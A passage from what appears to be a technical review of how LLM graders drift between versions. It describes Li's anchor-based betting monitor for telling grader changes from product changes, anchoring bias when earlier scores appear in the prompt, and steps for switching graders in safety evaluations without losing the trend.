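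These trials used only the audit's first and third questions. The GPT pair fails the second question and counts as reordered, because the rank correlation was 0.85 between the versions but 0.89 and 0.92 between repeated runs of the same version. All three open-weight pairs also fail it, including Qwen, whose change Zhang and Yang describe as mainly a moved origin. Applied literally, the audit would almost never recommend calibration. Testers could instead set a tolerance in advance for how many more decisions change between versions than when the same version grades twice.

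The anchors also measured the size of a shift unreliably. Their estimate was too high for Gemma (0.30, compared with 0.11 on the wider pool) and too low for the GPT pair (0.45, compared with 0.73). About 24 anchors were enough to diagnose a grader that worked properly, provided they included both sound and flawed proposals. With random samples of eight, sound and flawed proposals could not be compared 62 percent of the time.

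Apart from the code experiment, all of this evidence comes from research proposals, so the thresholds may not apply to safety transcripts, where most outputs should score 1. Even a perfect grader would give more than half of those transcripts the same score, so the first question is useful only with an anchor set that covers the whole scale.

### Assigning blame during continuous monitoring

Some companies use a grader to check a product continuously and respond when the product's scores fall, but they may not know that the provider has changed the grader. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) combines a monitor for the product with a second one for the grader.

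1. Before monitoring starts, collect 200 items with human labels and freeze them as anchors. Have the grader score them all, and record the average gap between its scores and the labels.
2. After every fifth new item from the product, pick an anchor at random and have the current grader score it again.
3. Update a running test of whether the gap has changed, and raise an anchor alarm when the evidence reaches a fixed threshold.
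4. Separately, raise a product alarm if the scores of new items fall too far.
5. If the anchor alarm comes before the product alarm, or within 300 items after it, blame the grader. If the product alarm sounds and no anchor alarm follows in time, blame the product.

The anchor items and their labels never change, so a change in the product can't affect them, and only a change in the grader can change the gap.

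The running test works like a series of bets that the grader has changed. The stake starts at 1, and after each anchor Li multiplies it by

1 + λ × (starting gap − new gap)

Li rescales the gaps to run from 0 to 1 and sets the size of the bet, λ, using only earlier anchors. If the grader hasn't changed, the new gap equals the starting gap on average, so the stake has no tendency to grow. By a theorem of Jean Ville, the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 in 100, however often anyone checks it. Li's first dataset, HelpSteer2, scores answers on five qualities, and each quality needs two bets, one that scoring has become harsher and one that it has become more lenient. With a threshold of 100 for each of the ten bets, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10 percent.

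If a grader becomes harsher and the rescaled gap falls by 0.075, a bet with λ = 1 grows by 7.5 percent per anchor on average. Without random variation, it would reach 100 after 64 anchors, or 320 new items.

An ordinary significance test raises too many false alarms under this kind of constant checking. A z-test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, and a stream of 1,200 items includes 240 anchors. When Li repeated a z-test after every anchor, it raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the streams in which nothing had changed. The betting method raised one in 3 percent of them.

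Li then replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader, which made the scores slightly more lenient. The anchor alarm went off in all 60 runs, typically about 500 items after the change. Two of these alarms probably came before the change, since a separate count that excludes early alarms gives 97 percent. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the method detected the change in 50 of 60 runs. It never wrongly attributed the change to the product, but this was an easy test, because the product monitor responds only to falling scores and the new grader raised them.

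A stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered the scores and could make a healthy product look worse. The method correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and in all 120 on the summaries. Shortening the wait for the anchor alarm after the product alarm from 300 items to 50 raised the number of HelpSteer2 runs wrongly attributed to the product from 10 to 29. A longer wait therefore makes the verdict more accurate but delays any response to a real fault in the product.

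Too few anchors can make the method useless. In a test with an artificial change to the grader, using 50 anchors and rescoring one every 20 items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. The product monitor received the changed grader's scores far more often than the anchor monitor did, so it reached its threshold first.

In half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt, the product had also become worse, but the rule still attributes the change only to the grader, so finding that the grader changed doesn't rule out a worse product. This limitation matters for safety reports because they often introduce a new model and a new grader together. A tester comparing two reports can avoid it by rescoring the old transcripts with the new grader. A single comparison with a sample size fixed in advance also doesn't need a test designed for continuous monitoring.

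Li pools the anchors across topics, so a change in the grader on only one topic could go unnoticed. The human labels must also stay correct, so people have to relabel the anchors if the safety policy changes.

### Old scores in the prompt

A grader's scores can shift when the model and its instructions stay the same but something else in the prompt changes. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* had eight graders score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier scores were random numbers below the pass mark, but the prompt didn't indicate this.

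Seven of the eight graders gave lower scores on average when the prompt included an earlier score and the attempt number. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. The attempt number may have caused part of the drop. On one story, GPT-4.1's score fell by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, but on one summary it gave higher scores when the earlier scores were higher.

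Wrong labels had a similar effect on real compliance checks of marketing messages. When GPT-4.1 reviewed messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly, it corrected 22 percent of them if the old label was hidden and 11 percent if it was shown. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore earlier results prevented the loss of accuracy on another set of these messages, but this instruction didn't reduce the drop in numeric scores on the one text used to test it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made that drop larger.

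If a company's software starts to include earlier scores in the prompt, the same grader can look harsher. The same effect could hide a real change in an anchor test, because the new grader may repeat any old scores or human labels attached to the anchors. The software should remove both before it sends the anchors to the grader.

### Changing graders without losing the trend

1. Pin the grader to a dated version if the provider offers one. Save the full prompt, the settings, the code that reads the replies, and the raw replies themselves. Pinning doesn't prevent a provider from withdrawing a version or changing the software that runs it, so rescore a dozen fixed transcripts at regular intervals.
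2. Build an anchor set with human labels for each kind of test. Include clear non-cases, the most severe cases and many transcripts near the cut-off. Between 24 and 100 anchors can reveal most of the changes described here. Keep them private, because a newer grader may have seen public ones in training.
3. Save several thousand ordinary transcripts as well. They don't need labels. An anchor set rich in severe and borderline cases can't show how often the new grader flags ordinary harmless outputs.
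4. Run the old and new graders side by side before the old one disappears, and run each of them twice. Check first whether the new one still uses the whole scale on the anchors, then how many verdicts change beyond the normal variation between runs, and finally how far the average and the flagged rate have moved.
5. Withhold the new grader if its scores have collapsed, or try another prompt and repeat the check. If it has reordered the transcripts, rescore the old ones. If only its harshness has changed, re-equate the scores with the methods for human raters, and confirm the result on anchors that played no part in the fitting.
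6. Publish the old model's result under both graders next to the new model's result. Readers can then see how much of the change came from the grader.

If the old transcripts no longer exist, the tester can run the old model again on the original prompts, as long as the provider still offers the same version. If neither the transcripts nor the old model is available, human labels for the new results can't correct the old results, and the tester should start a new series.
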